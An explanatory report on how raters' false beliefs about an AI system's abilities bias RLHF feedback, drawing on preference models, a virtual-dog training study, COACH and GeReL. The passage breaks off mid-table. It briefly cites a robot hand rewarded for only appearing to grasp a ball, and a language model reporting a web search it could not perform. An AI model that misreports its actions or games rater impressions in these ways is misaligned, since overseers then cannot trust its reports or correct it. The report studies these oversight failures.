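# How raters' mistaken beliefs about AI capabilities distort human feedback

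## How ratings train an AI system, and where beliefs about the system enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to behave in ways that people judge to be good. It suits tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write down a rule for it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip or replying kindly to a worried question. This report uses "rater" for anyone who supplies these judgements, including people the literature calls labelers, annotators, trainers or evaluators. Raters judge a system's behaviour against their capability beliefs, which are their beliefs about how skilled the system is, what tools it has and what effects its actions have. If these beliefs are wrong, even a careful rater with clear values can give feedback that trains the system in the wrong direction.

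### From ratings to behaviour

The usual procedure goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), whose experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. As the system acts, software records trajectories, which are sequences of situations and the actions taken in them. A rater sees pairs of clips from these trajectories, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says they can't be compared. Pairs that can't be compared are dropped from the data. A neural network then fits a reward function to the rater's choices. The function gives each step of behaviour a number, and the fitting adjusts these numbers until the clips that raters preferred tend to have higher totals. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the system's behaviour to collect more of the predicted reward.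 Raters compare clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle continues.

The reward function saves labour, because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. In these experiments, raters took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The fitted function scored the rest, so a mistake in their feedback also affected the scoring of behaviour they had not rated.

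*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure for language models in three steps. Developers first train a model to answer questions and follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between replies and use them to train a reward model, usually another language model, which gives any reply a single score. Finally, the first model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the first model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now one part of post-training, a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF remains the main tool for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as tone.

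In this field, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. Dynamics are the probabilities of what follows each action, such as how likely a car is to stop in time if it brakes on ice. The return of a trajectory is the total reward along it. The advantage of an action under a policy is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards, minus the expected return from following the policy throughout.

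Return and advantage can rank the same two clips in opposite orders. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher return because the scrape lowers the return of the second, while the crash happens after the first clip ends. The second has the higher advantage relative to the best possible driving because the car could not have done better. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

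### The standard preference model

To get from choices to rewards, a learning algorithm needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that a rater prefers one trajectory to another. The standard one depends only on the difference in return:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(return of A − return of B)))

Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

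Suppose that trajectory A has a return of 3 and trajectory B has a return of 2. The formula gives a 73% chance that the rater chooses A, based on the gap of 1. The chance would be 95% if the gap were 3 and 50% if there were no gap. The learning algorithm applies the formula in reverse, so if raters choose A 73% of the time, it estimates that A's return is one point higher than B's.

Another rater might want exactly the same things but wrongly expect A to yield only 1. For this rater the gap is 1 − 2 = −1, and the chance of choosing A falls to about 27%. The algorithm uses only the choices, so it puts A one point below B when A is really one point above. More data makes this wrong answer look more certain. With 100 comparisons, the observed share of choices for A would typically fall within four or five percentage points of 27%, and with 10,000, within half a point.

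Strictly read, the formula does not account for such a rater, because it adds up only the rewards of the steps in the clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible and loses one point per step. Trajectory A goes left and loses 1 point, while trajectory B goes the other way and loses 2. Under the formula, A has a 73% chance of being chosen, whoever is judging. But two raters who both want the robot to reach the treasure may disagree because they hold different beliefs about the grid. A rater who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, has good reason to choose A, and one who believes that the left is a dead end has good reason to choose B. Marklund and Van Roy also point out that the reward functions fitted in the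 2017 experiments gave credit for rewards that were still to come, which is some evidence that real raters look ahead in this way.

### A robot vacuum and an unstated assumption

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum that can clean most floors but not hardwood, which is too slippery for it and may leave it stuck. In one run, the vacuum cleans most of the house but stays out of the living room, which has a hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know about the problem sees a neglected room and gives the run a low rating, but would have given it a high one if they had known.

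In another run, the robot gets stuck in the living room and still manages to clean it, though much less efficiently. If the owner believes the robot handles only one room at a time, they will think it is doing its job and give it a high rating it does not deserve.

The owner's values are sound in both runs, but both ratings push the learned reward towards the living room. A policy trained on them would send the robot to the one floor it cannot manage. Gong and Zhang call such ratings "biased (not just noisy)". Their example is imaginary, and the two errors add up partly by luck, but nothing in the method would make them cancel.

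Standard reward learning methods assume, often without stating it, that the rater's beliefs about how the environment works are correct. Shaheen, West and Zhang call this assumption matched dynamics in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. Under this assumption, a strange judgement can only come from strange preferences or random error, and the fitted reward function has to account for it. Shaheen and colleagues describe people who avoid a safe shortcut because they falsely believe it is dangerous. A system that learns from them may infer that people like long routes, and could then take long routes even where nobody sees any danger. Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL, drops the assumption and tries to estimate the rater's beliefs along with the reward function.

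### Four routes from belief to feedback

Matched dynamics concerns what actions lead to. Capability beliefs are broader than that, and they can change feedback by at least four routes.

In the vacuum example, the rating depends on what the rater expects to happen when the vacuum drives onto hardwood. Two later cases also depend on the expected effects of an action. In one, raters have to guess how likely a coffee-delivery robot is to spill the coffee while it holds an umbrella. The other is a cliff-walking game in which the ground may or may not be slippery.

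A rater can be right about all of that and still misjudge how well the system will act later. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short route along a cliff edge or a long route well away from it. The short route is better if the car will reproduce the drive exactly and continue to drive well, but the long one is better if it will make mistakes. A rater who overestimates a mediocre car will therefore train it to take the cliff route, and a rater who underestimates a good car will train it to take a needlessly long one. Dandekar and colleagues build a preference model on the idea that such raters judge each action by its advantage under the policy they imagine. Their self-driving experiment illustrates how these beliefs affect feedback, as does an earlier experiment in which people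 trained a virtual dog.

Sometimes the rater is wrong about what the system has just done. In a well-known case, raters watching a video gave good marks to a simulated robot hand that seemed to hold a ball but was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that such feedback is still informative if we know what the rater believed. It shows that the rater likes the ball being grasped, so a learning algorithm should credit the approval to grasping rather than hovering. Similarly, a language model may report a web search that it had no tool to carry out, and a rater who thinks it had one may believe the report.

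Finally, beliefs about a system affect how carefully the rater checks its output. Someone who trusts the system looks less closely and so bases the judgement on less of the evidence. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that limited time, attention or care can leave a rater with a partial view even when everything is on the screen. They also calculate how such oversights can distort comparisons. Suppose one kind of action always looks to be worth 1. Another kind looks to be worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the rater overlooks its value and counts it as 0. The second kind has the higher average even with the oversights (4 against 1), but it loses 60% of the comparisons, so the learned preference goes to the first. How carefully raters check also matters in a later case, where people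 review labels suggested by an AI system.

One belief can affect a rating in several ways at once. A rater who thinks highly of a coding assistant may expect its program to work, assume the assistant has tested it, and skip reading it.

### Other reasons why feedback goes wrong

Raters also make slips. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. In the example above, that lowers the chance of choosing A from 73% to about 71%. Another common method multiplies the gap in return by a rationality parameter, which is set low for erratic raters. Halving the parameter from 1 lowers the chance from 73% to 62%. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a single fixed value treats every departure from the formula as uniform noise, when real errors are systematic and depend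 on the context. The example supports their objection in the case of false beliefs. Both kinds of noise move the probability towards 50% but never past it, so neither can produce the mistaken rater's 27%.

Averaging over many raters does not help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that independent errors centred on a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, while a lasting shift in one direction remains and enters the reward model. They apply this to stress among raters, as a hypothesis rather than a finding. The statistical point holds for any cause of the shift, including a false belief that raters share because they all read the same product description.

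Horter and colleagues propose having a language model look for signs of cognitive bias in each comparison and giving suspect comparisons less weight. That could work for errors of reasoning, but the vacuum owner reasoned sensibly from a false premise to a low rating. Giving that rating less weight also would not recover the high rating that a better-informed owner would have given.

Not knowing the right answer is a different problem from being mistaken about the system. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, which Casper and colleagues cite, people evaluating machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. They failed to judge the text, whatever they thought of the system that wrote it. The vacuum's owner, by contrast, can see which rooms are clean and lacks only a fact about the robot. The boundary is not sharp, because in Lang and Forré's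 theory a rater who cannot tell whether a proof is correct also holds a belief about what the system has produced. In practice, though, raters who cannot judge the output need expertise or help with checking, while raters who are mistaken about the system might only need to be told a fact about it.

Finally, raters may want different things. Casper and colleagues report that agreement among raters, and between raters and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77% in three projects that trained language models, and they criticise treating the disagreement as noise. Some of it may reflect real differences in values. But two vacuum owners who want the same things would also disagree if only one of them knew about the hardwood, and from their ratings alone this would look like a difference in taste.

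Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend testing whether raters answer equivalent questions consistently before treating their answers as preferences. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They warn that consistency checks alone miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". The checks would also miss a settled false belief about a system, since the owner who knows nothing about the hardwood would give the same low rating every time.

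## Virtual dog training: ratings that depend on expected skill

People often judge an action by comparing it with what they expected from whoever took it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people do this when they train a computer character. Many methods for learning from live feedback had assumed that an action in a given situation earns the same rating however skilled the learner is. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-independent, as opposed to policy-dependent feedback, which changes with the learner's current behaviour.

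In earlier studies, trainers gave less feedback as the learner improved. This hinted that their feedback depended on the learner's policy, but they could also have been getting tired.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Participants were told that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" from earlier training, and they saw an example of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green.

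After every step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50. Labels marked levels of punishment (scolding and a mild electric shock) and reward (praise and treats), with "Do Nothing" at zero.

Each participant trained the dog for three episodes, which all started in the same place and ended at the goal. The ratings had no effect on the dog, because the researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance. In the first two episodes, the dog performed badly for one group, alright for another and well for a third. In the last episode it performed alright for everyone, so the groups are called improving, steady and degrading. The researchers then compared the ratings for the first step of the last episode, which was identical in all three groups.

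| Group | Dog in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Wilcoxon signed-rank test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

The groups differed overall (Kruskal–Wallis test, p < 0.01). In pairwise Mann–Whitney tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, the improving group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both). The steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly.

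The gap between the improving and steady groups is large, at 28 points or about 1.2 standard deviations. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since everyone had already rated two episodes. The evidence that the improving group's average rating was above zero is weaker. It passes the usual significance threshold only because the researchers had predicted the direction and used a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. At least half of this group gave 24 or more, but others punished the step hard enough to pull the mean down to 9.8. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report the number of participants.

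The experiment shows that a belief about skill can change how people rate the same action, even turning punishment into praise. Participants didn't need to be wrong about the dog for this to happen, since anyone who had watched it cross the green squares twice had good reason to think it was bad at the task. A false belief would presumably have the same effect, because raters who hold one have no way of noticing that it is false.

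### Ratings as a measure of improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage of an action over the learner's current policy. Suppose the dog has three options at the start. Walking into the green is worth 0, the detour is worth 5 and the best route is worth 10. Each option's rating then depends on what the dog usually does.

| What the dog usually does | Rating for the green squares | Rating for the detour | Rating for the best route |
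|---|---|---|---|
| Walks into the green (0) | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes the detour (5) | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the best route (10) | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The detour's value is always 5, but its rating can be +5, 0 or −5. If the dog's behaviour is mixed, the rating falls gradually as the dog takes the best route more often. A dog that takes the best route 20% of the time and otherwise walks into the green averages 2, so the detour earns +3. If it takes the best route 80% of the time, it averages 8 and the detour earns −3.

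These ratings match what behaviour analysts teach animal trainers. Trainers reward a half-right action while it is still an improvement, and stop rewarding it once the animal can do better. They give the strongest feedback for the biggest changes. They also praise a good action less as it becomes a habit. The last column shows this pattern, with the rating for the best route falling from 10 to 0. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this saves the trainer work, because a learner that already behaves well needs no more praise.

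The data only partly fit this account. If the ratings were pure advantages, the steady group's ratings should have averaged about zero, since the dog did what it had done twice before, and the degrading group's should have been the lowest. Instead, the steady group gave the lowest ratings.

One possible reason is that participants had seen a good dog in the examples and marked the detour down for falling short of it. Another is that they expected two rounds of training to have had some effect. If a trainer expects the dog to take the best route half the time and the detour otherwise, the average is 7.5, so another detour would be rated −2.5. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Comparison with the best possible behaviour cannot explain the ratings on its own, because no action can beat that standard, yet the improving group tended to give praise.

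Later work often states the finding more strongly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends the method described below, builds on the idea that human feedback is an unbiased estimate of the advantage, or right on average. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cites the dog experiment as showing that trainers tend to reward improvement rather than absolute performance. The steady group's ratings suggest that both matter, or that trainers measure improvement against something other than the dog's past behaviour.

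### Treating the ratings as a fixed reward

An algorithm that assumes policy-independent feedback can fail badly on such ratings. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, predicts how the trainer would rate each action and chooses the one with the highest predicted rating. It treats every rating as a sample of one fixed function.

In the example above, suppose the trainer rates the detour while the dog is still unskilled, so TAMER records +5. Later the dog learns the best route, and the trainer's ratings for it shrink towards 0. If TAMER's prediction for the best route falls with them, it will eventually drop below the +5 stored for the detour, and the dog will go back to the detour. Each rating was accurate for the dog's skill at the time, but TAMER wrongly compares ratings that the trainer gave against different baselines.

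MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and move forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large signal, and then taught it to move towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it one small reward for staying, it moved forward.

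Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 8 for staying and 5 for moving. A single reward of 1 then pulls the prediction for staying down towards 1, and once it drops below 5, the robot moves. The trainer meant the reward as praise, but it worked as a punishment because it was lower than TAMER had predicted.

### How COACH uses the ratings

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback that depends on the learner's policy. It does not store a predicted rating for each action. Instead, each rating directly changes how likely the learner is to repeat the action:

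change in the policy = learning rate × (direction that makes the action more likely) × rating ÷ (current probability of the action)

A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a rating of zero changes nothing. The division compensates for common actions receiving more ratings than rare ones. Under this rule, even a small reward for staying makes staying more likely, and a trainer can stop praising a habit without weakening it.

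The researchers compared the algorithms in a simulated grid with a row of bad squares between the start and the goal. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times. When the simulated trainer gave each action a fixed rating, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the trainer gave exact advantages, COACH did best and TAMER did very badly at first. TAMER's median run caught up after about ten episodes, but 29% of its runs had still not improved after 100.

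In the robot trials, COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. The trainer in these trials was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used the strategies that suit COACH, so the result is weak evidence of how well an ordinary user would do.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on a poor policy when trainers give other kinds of feedback, such as a simple verdict on whether each action was right. This happens because COACH ignores discounting, the practice of giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones. In their example, going left leads to a total reward of about 14 and going right to about 10, but the 10 comes sooner. If each step of delay cuts a reward to less than about 60% of its value, going right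 is better, but COACH would still go left. Their variant, E-COACH, includes the discount, and they prove that it converges for all three kinds of feedback they consider.

It is less clear how badly TAMER handles advantages. Shah and colleagues also found that it performed poorly in a small grid world. But they argue that it should find the right actions if its predictions adjust quickly enough to the changing ratings, since the best action has the highest advantage at any moment.

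### When the trainer misjudges the learner

A trainer would have to know the learner's policy to give exact advantages. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers can only estimate it by watching what the learner does, and they leave open how accurate those estimates are and what effect errors would have. Their simulations do not test this, because the simulated trainer computed each advantage from the learner's actual policy. The proof for E-COACH also assumes exact advantages. The effect of errors can be partly worked out mathematically, and it depends on what the trainer gets wrong.

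Suppose first that the trainer knows how good each action is and misjudges only the learner's average. The ratings for all the actions available in a situation are then too high or too low by the same amount. In its simplest form, COACH still works with these ratings. The probabilities of the actions must add up to 1, so pushing all of them down equally has no effect on average.

If a dog chooses each of the three options a third of the time, its average is 5 and the correct ratings are −5, 0 and +5. A trainer who thinks the dog is nearly perfect would give −10, −5 and 0. The differences between the options are the same, so the dog learns the same thing in the long run, but learning is less reliable in the short run. A dog that tries the detour gets −5 and becomes more likely to take either of the other options, including the walk into the green.

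This tolerance is weaker in practical versions of COACH, which keep an eligibility trace, a record of recent actions that lets a rating affect earlier decisions as well as the latest one. Exact advantages average zero over the learner's own choices, so later ratings do not distort the credit for earlier actions. If the trainer misjudges the learner, the average is no longer zero. For example, if a trainer underestimates the dog in one part of the grid and praises it too generously there, some of the extra praise goes to the steps that led there. The dog then learns to visit that part even when going there doesn't help with the task.

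The damage is greater if the trainer is wrong about what the learner will do next. In Dandekar and colleagues' example of the car on the cliff road, suppose the short route is worth 10 to a flawless driver but only 2 to this car, which sometimes slips. The long route is worth 7 to both. A trainer who imagines a flawless driver will favour the short route by 3 points, when it is worse by 5. This error reverses the ranking of the two routes, so COACH would learn to take the worse one.

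Researchers know little about how well ordinary users can track a learner's skill. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid more attention to how systems learn from users' feedback than to whether users can tell if that feedback improved a policy.

### Ratings that drift during training

A larger set of ratings gives some support to the idea that standards change during training. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed live feedback from 50 people who each guided learners in three visual games, spending five minutes on a bowling game and ten minutes on each of two search games. Ji and Chen suspected that people reward exploration at first and later expect the learner to head for the goal. When they plotted clips so that similar behaviour appeared close together, neighbouring clips often had very different ratings, especially in the search games.

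Rising expectations could explain that pattern, but it would also appear if people got tired, lost attention or used the scale carelessly. Unlike the dog experiment, this study did not assign people to different expectations, so its results can't separate these causes.

Ji and Chen's remedy does not require knowing the cause. They turn the ratings into comparisons between clips, but only within the same stretch of ten ratings, or about five seconds. Each stretch yields 45 pairs, and a difference of less than 5% of the rating range counts as a tie. A trainer's opinion of the learner will hardly change in five seconds, so it affects both ratings in a pair about equally. In the dog example, the best route beats the detour by 5 points whether the ratings are +10 and +5 or 0 and −5. When the feedback was good, reward models trained on these comparisons outperformed models trained on the raw ratings.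 Ji and Chen also combined many trainers' models by vote, which made the method less dependent on any one person.

The comparisons used in standard RLHF should have the same protection if the rater thinks both clips come from equally skilled systems and is wrong only about their general skill level. They don't have it in the cliff-road case, where the rater's belief changes which action looks better.

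### Expectations set by a description

Participants in the dog experiment had watched the dog for two episodes before the key step. Other researchers have shown that a description alone can change people's judgements. These researchers collected opinions about a system and did not train it, but their questions were similar to those a rater might answer.

Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, gave each of 24 participants either high or low expectations of one of two robot pets, the dinosaur Pleo or the dog AIBO. Participants with lower expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent, although the researchers had predicted that people would see what they had been led to expect. With an average of six people per combination of robot and expectation, the study is too small to estimate the size of the effect with much precision.

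Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, found an effect in the same direction in a larger experiment with a travel-booking chatbot. Before using it, participants read that it was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A control group read no description. The chatbot was really one of five customer-support workers, who did not know which description the participant had seen, so the quality of the service was about the same in every group. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected they were talking to a human, which left 140 for the analysis.

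As intended, the descriptions changed people's expectations. On a five-point scale, they expected a usability of 2.41 from characters described as less competent and 3.10 from those described as more competent. After the conversation, they rated the "less competent" characters higher, at 4.02 compared with 3.58. The gap in willingness to keep using the service was larger, at 4.25 compared with 3.42. The kinds of words people used did not differ significantly, which suggests that expectations changed the ratings more than they changed the conversations.

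In a second study, Khadpe and colleagues recruited 120 people and compared five characters of increasing competence, plus a control group. Willingness to keep using the chatbot fell from 4.42 for the toddler to 3.35 for the trained professional, with most of the decline between the toddler and the next character. The toddler scored significantly higher than the three most competent characters, but the other four did not differ significantly from one another. Very low expectations therefore clearly made people more willing to continue, but there is little evidence that smaller differences in expectations had an effect.

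The effect also depends on whether people have used the system. In a third study, 80 people read a description of the chatbot and said how likely they were to try it, without talking to it. Interest averaged 2.95 for the competent characters and 1.5 for the others. A rater who judges mainly from a description may thus favour the system that sounds more capable, while one who has just used that system may mark it down for falling short of expectations.

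Even after use, high expectations do not always lower ratings. Khadpe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated an interactive system higher if they had first seen a positive review of it. In their first study, people were more willing to cooperate with a chatbot that they expected to be warm (4.23 against 3.85). Psychologists use "contrast" for judging an experience by its distance from expectations, and "assimilation" for adjusting one's perception towards what one expected. A developer correcting ratings for expectations would need to know which effect was present, because the corrections go in opposite directions. The hidden operators performed at a human level, so low expectations were easy to exceed. Khadpe and colleagues did not test a system that failed at its task.

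*Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment on robot failure. It used videos of two robots: Furhat, a stationary talking head with an expressive projected face, and Pepper, a wheeled humanoid whose face does not move. A first study with 200 valid responses confirmed that a video of two or three minutes could raise or lower people's opinion of a robot's abilities. This is unsurprising, since the negative videos showed the robot misunderstanding people and shutting down.

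In the main study, which had 415 valid responses, people watched one of these videos and then saw the same robot make mistakes in a museum. For half of them, the robot apologised and gave a one-sentence reason after each mistake. The explanations improved opinions of Furhat, especially among people with low expectations, but made little difference for Pepper. Yadollahi and colleagues suggest that the robot's form and style of interaction may determine whether an explanation helps. They measured opinions straight after the videos, so the study does not show how long the expectations lasted.

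UC Santa Cruz's *robotic etiquette* describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Laurel Riek had people hang a large banner together with a mobile robot. The robot made deliberate mistakes, such as dropping its end. People who had been warned that it might malfunction recovered from the errors more quickly than those who hadn't.

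## A coffee-delivery robot: inferring values and beliefs together

People can also form expectations of a robot from its appearance alone, and a developer who sees only their ratings will not know what they expected. Gong and Zhang designed GeReL (Generalized Reward Learning with biased beliefs about domain dynamics) for this situation. It uses a single set of ratings to infer both what a rater wants and what the rater thinks the robot's actions will do. The researchers tested it on simulated raters and then on people who rated a robot that fetches coffee in the rain.

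### How GeReL expects people to rate

GeReL assumes that a rater works out the best policy for the robot and then rates a trajectory by how closely it matches that policy. The policy they arrive at depends on their values and their beliefs about the robot.

GeReL represents the rater's values as weights on the features of a situation, such as whether the robot is wet. The rater's reward for a situation is the weighted sum of its features. GeReL represents beliefs as a table of how likely the rater thinks each outcome is for every situation and action. It is given the features and the robot's true dynamics, and estimates the weights and the table.

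The imagined policy gives every action some probability, with more going to the actions that look better to the rater. The predicted rating is:

expected rating = highest possible rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability that the imagined policy assigns to the robot's first action, p₂ is the probability of its second, and so on for all n steps. Taking the nth root of their product gives the geometric mean, so long trajectories don't score lower just because they have more steps.

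Suppose the highest rating is 5 and the robot takes three actions, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is 0.648, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is about 0.87, which gives an expected rating of about 4.3. If the last probability is 0.1 instead, the rating falls to about 2.2. An ordinary average would give about 3.2, so a single low probability lowers the rating more under the geometric mean.

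Two raters with the same values could rate the same trajectory differently. If the last action is opening an umbrella while holding coffee, a rater who thinks the robot can manage it might give it a probability of 0.8, while one who expects a spill might give it 0.1.

### Working back from the ratings

GeReL starts with a guess about the rater's weights and beliefs. It computes the best policy under that guess, predicts the ratings and compares them with the real ones. It then adjusts the guess to predict the ratings better and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

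Gong and Zhang want to find the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each combination of weights and beliefs given the ratings. Calculating it exactly is too hard, so they use variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simpler distribution to bring it as close as possible to the posterior.

The simpler distribution for the weights is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions. GeReL learns its centre, while the researchers fix its spread in advance. GeReL represents the beliefs with a separate Dirichlet distribution for each pair of situation and action. A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. For example, if the only outcomes are "spill" and "no spill", parameters of 8 and 2 give an average spill probability of 80%. Parameters of 80 and 20 give the same average with much less uncertainty.

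GeReL adjusts the centre of the Gaussian and the parameters of the Dirichlet distributions to maximise a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

L(q) = E_q[log p(ratings, trajectories, weights, beliefs) − log q(weights, beliefs)]

In this formula, q is the simpler distribution and E_q is an average over guesses drawn from it. The first term favours guesses that predict the ratings well and were plausible to begin with. The second favours a spread-out q, so that it is no more certain than the ratings justify.

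GeReL estimates this average by sampling because it can't be computed directly. In each round, it draws several combinations of weights and beliefs, works out the best policy for each, and uses the results to estimate which way to move the parameters. To make these estimates less noisy, GeReL subtracts a control variate, a random quantity that averages zero but tends to rise and fall with the noise. Solving for a new policy with every sample is manageable in a small grid but would take a lot of computation in a large environment.

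### Simulated raters with the controls mixed up

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on a 7-by-7 grid. One random corner had a reward with a weight of 5, and another had a penalty with a weight of −5. The closer a square was to either corner, the more that corner affected its value. The robot could move up, down, left or right, and it moved randomly to produce trajectories for rating.

The simulated raters had one of two false beliefs about the robot's controls. Some thought that up and down were reversed. Others thought the controls were rotated, so that "up" would move the robot left, "down" would move it right, "left" would move it up and "right" would move it down.

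The researchers compared GeReL with three other methods. One was a version of GeReL that assumed the rater knew the robot's true dynamics. Another was MaxEnt-IRL (maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning), which also used the true dynamics but inferred rewards from demonstrations of good behaviour instead of ratings. The demonstrations came from the policy that the simulated rater had in mind.

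The remaining method was a version of SERD (Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics). Researchers had already tried to infer beliefs and values together from people's actions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) presents an algorithm that infers someone's preferences, beliefs and biases from their moves in a simple grid world. Herman, Gindele and colleagues introduced SERD in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). It estimates a demonstrator's reward function, their beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics by searching for the combination that makes the demonstrations most likely. Gong and Zhang adapted it to ratings for their comparison.

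The table shows each method's errors. The reward and belief errors are distances from the true values. The policy error is the difference between the estimated policy and the one the rater had in mind, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions.

| Method | Reward error: reversed | Reward error: rotated | Belief error: reversed | Belief error: rotated | Policy error: reversed | Policy error: rotated |
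|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| SERD, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 17.62 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| GeReL with fixed beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 1.46 | 1.43 |
| MaxEnt-IRL | 23.32 | 28.02 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 1.68 | 1.55 |

Both fixed-belief methods use the true dynamics, so they have the same belief errors, 0.56 and 0.91, which measure how far the simulated raters' beliefs were from the truth. GeReL removed about nine-tenths of that error, while SERD removed about a third. Gong and Zhang attribute SERD's weaker results to the way it calculates future reward, which smooths out differences between situations.

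GeReL estimated rewards less accurately than beliefs. Its reward errors were sizeable, though about half those of the fixed-belief methods, and it found the right pattern of good and bad squares.

The fixed-belief methods learned preferences opposite to the rater's. Suppose the reward is in the top left corner, the penalty is in the bottom left, and the rater thinks up and down are reversed. The rater wants the robot to go to the top and believes "down" will take it there, so they give high ratings to trajectories with many "down" actions. If an algorithm uses the true effect of "down" and treats the rater as knowing it too, it will infer that the rater likes the bottom of the grid.

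This test favours GeReL because the simulated raters behaved as the method assumes. They compared each action with an imagined best policy, and their beliefs never changed. A real person who saw the robot go down whenever it chose "down" would soon stop believing that the controls were reversed.

### People rate a humanoid and a wheeled robot

In a test with people, Gong and Zhang used a standard planning problem in which a robot buys coffee at a café and takes it to someone's office. If it rains, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella, but if it holds an umbrella and a cup at once, it may spill the coffee. Six yes-or-no features describe each situation, including whether it is raining and whether the robot has the coffee.

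One group of participants saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a wheeled one. The researchers expected people to judge the robots' abilities by their appearance. Both robots gave the same demonstrations, but the researchers set the true probability of spilling coffee while using the umbrella lower for the humanoid.

They recruited 20 people for each group on Amazon Mechanical Turk. To catch careless raters, they included a demonstration with random actions, which should have received the lowest rating. They excluded people who failed this check or finished in under three minutes, which left 12 valid raters per group, aged 23 to 61.

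Before the demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale.

| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is the robot to spill the coffee while using an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
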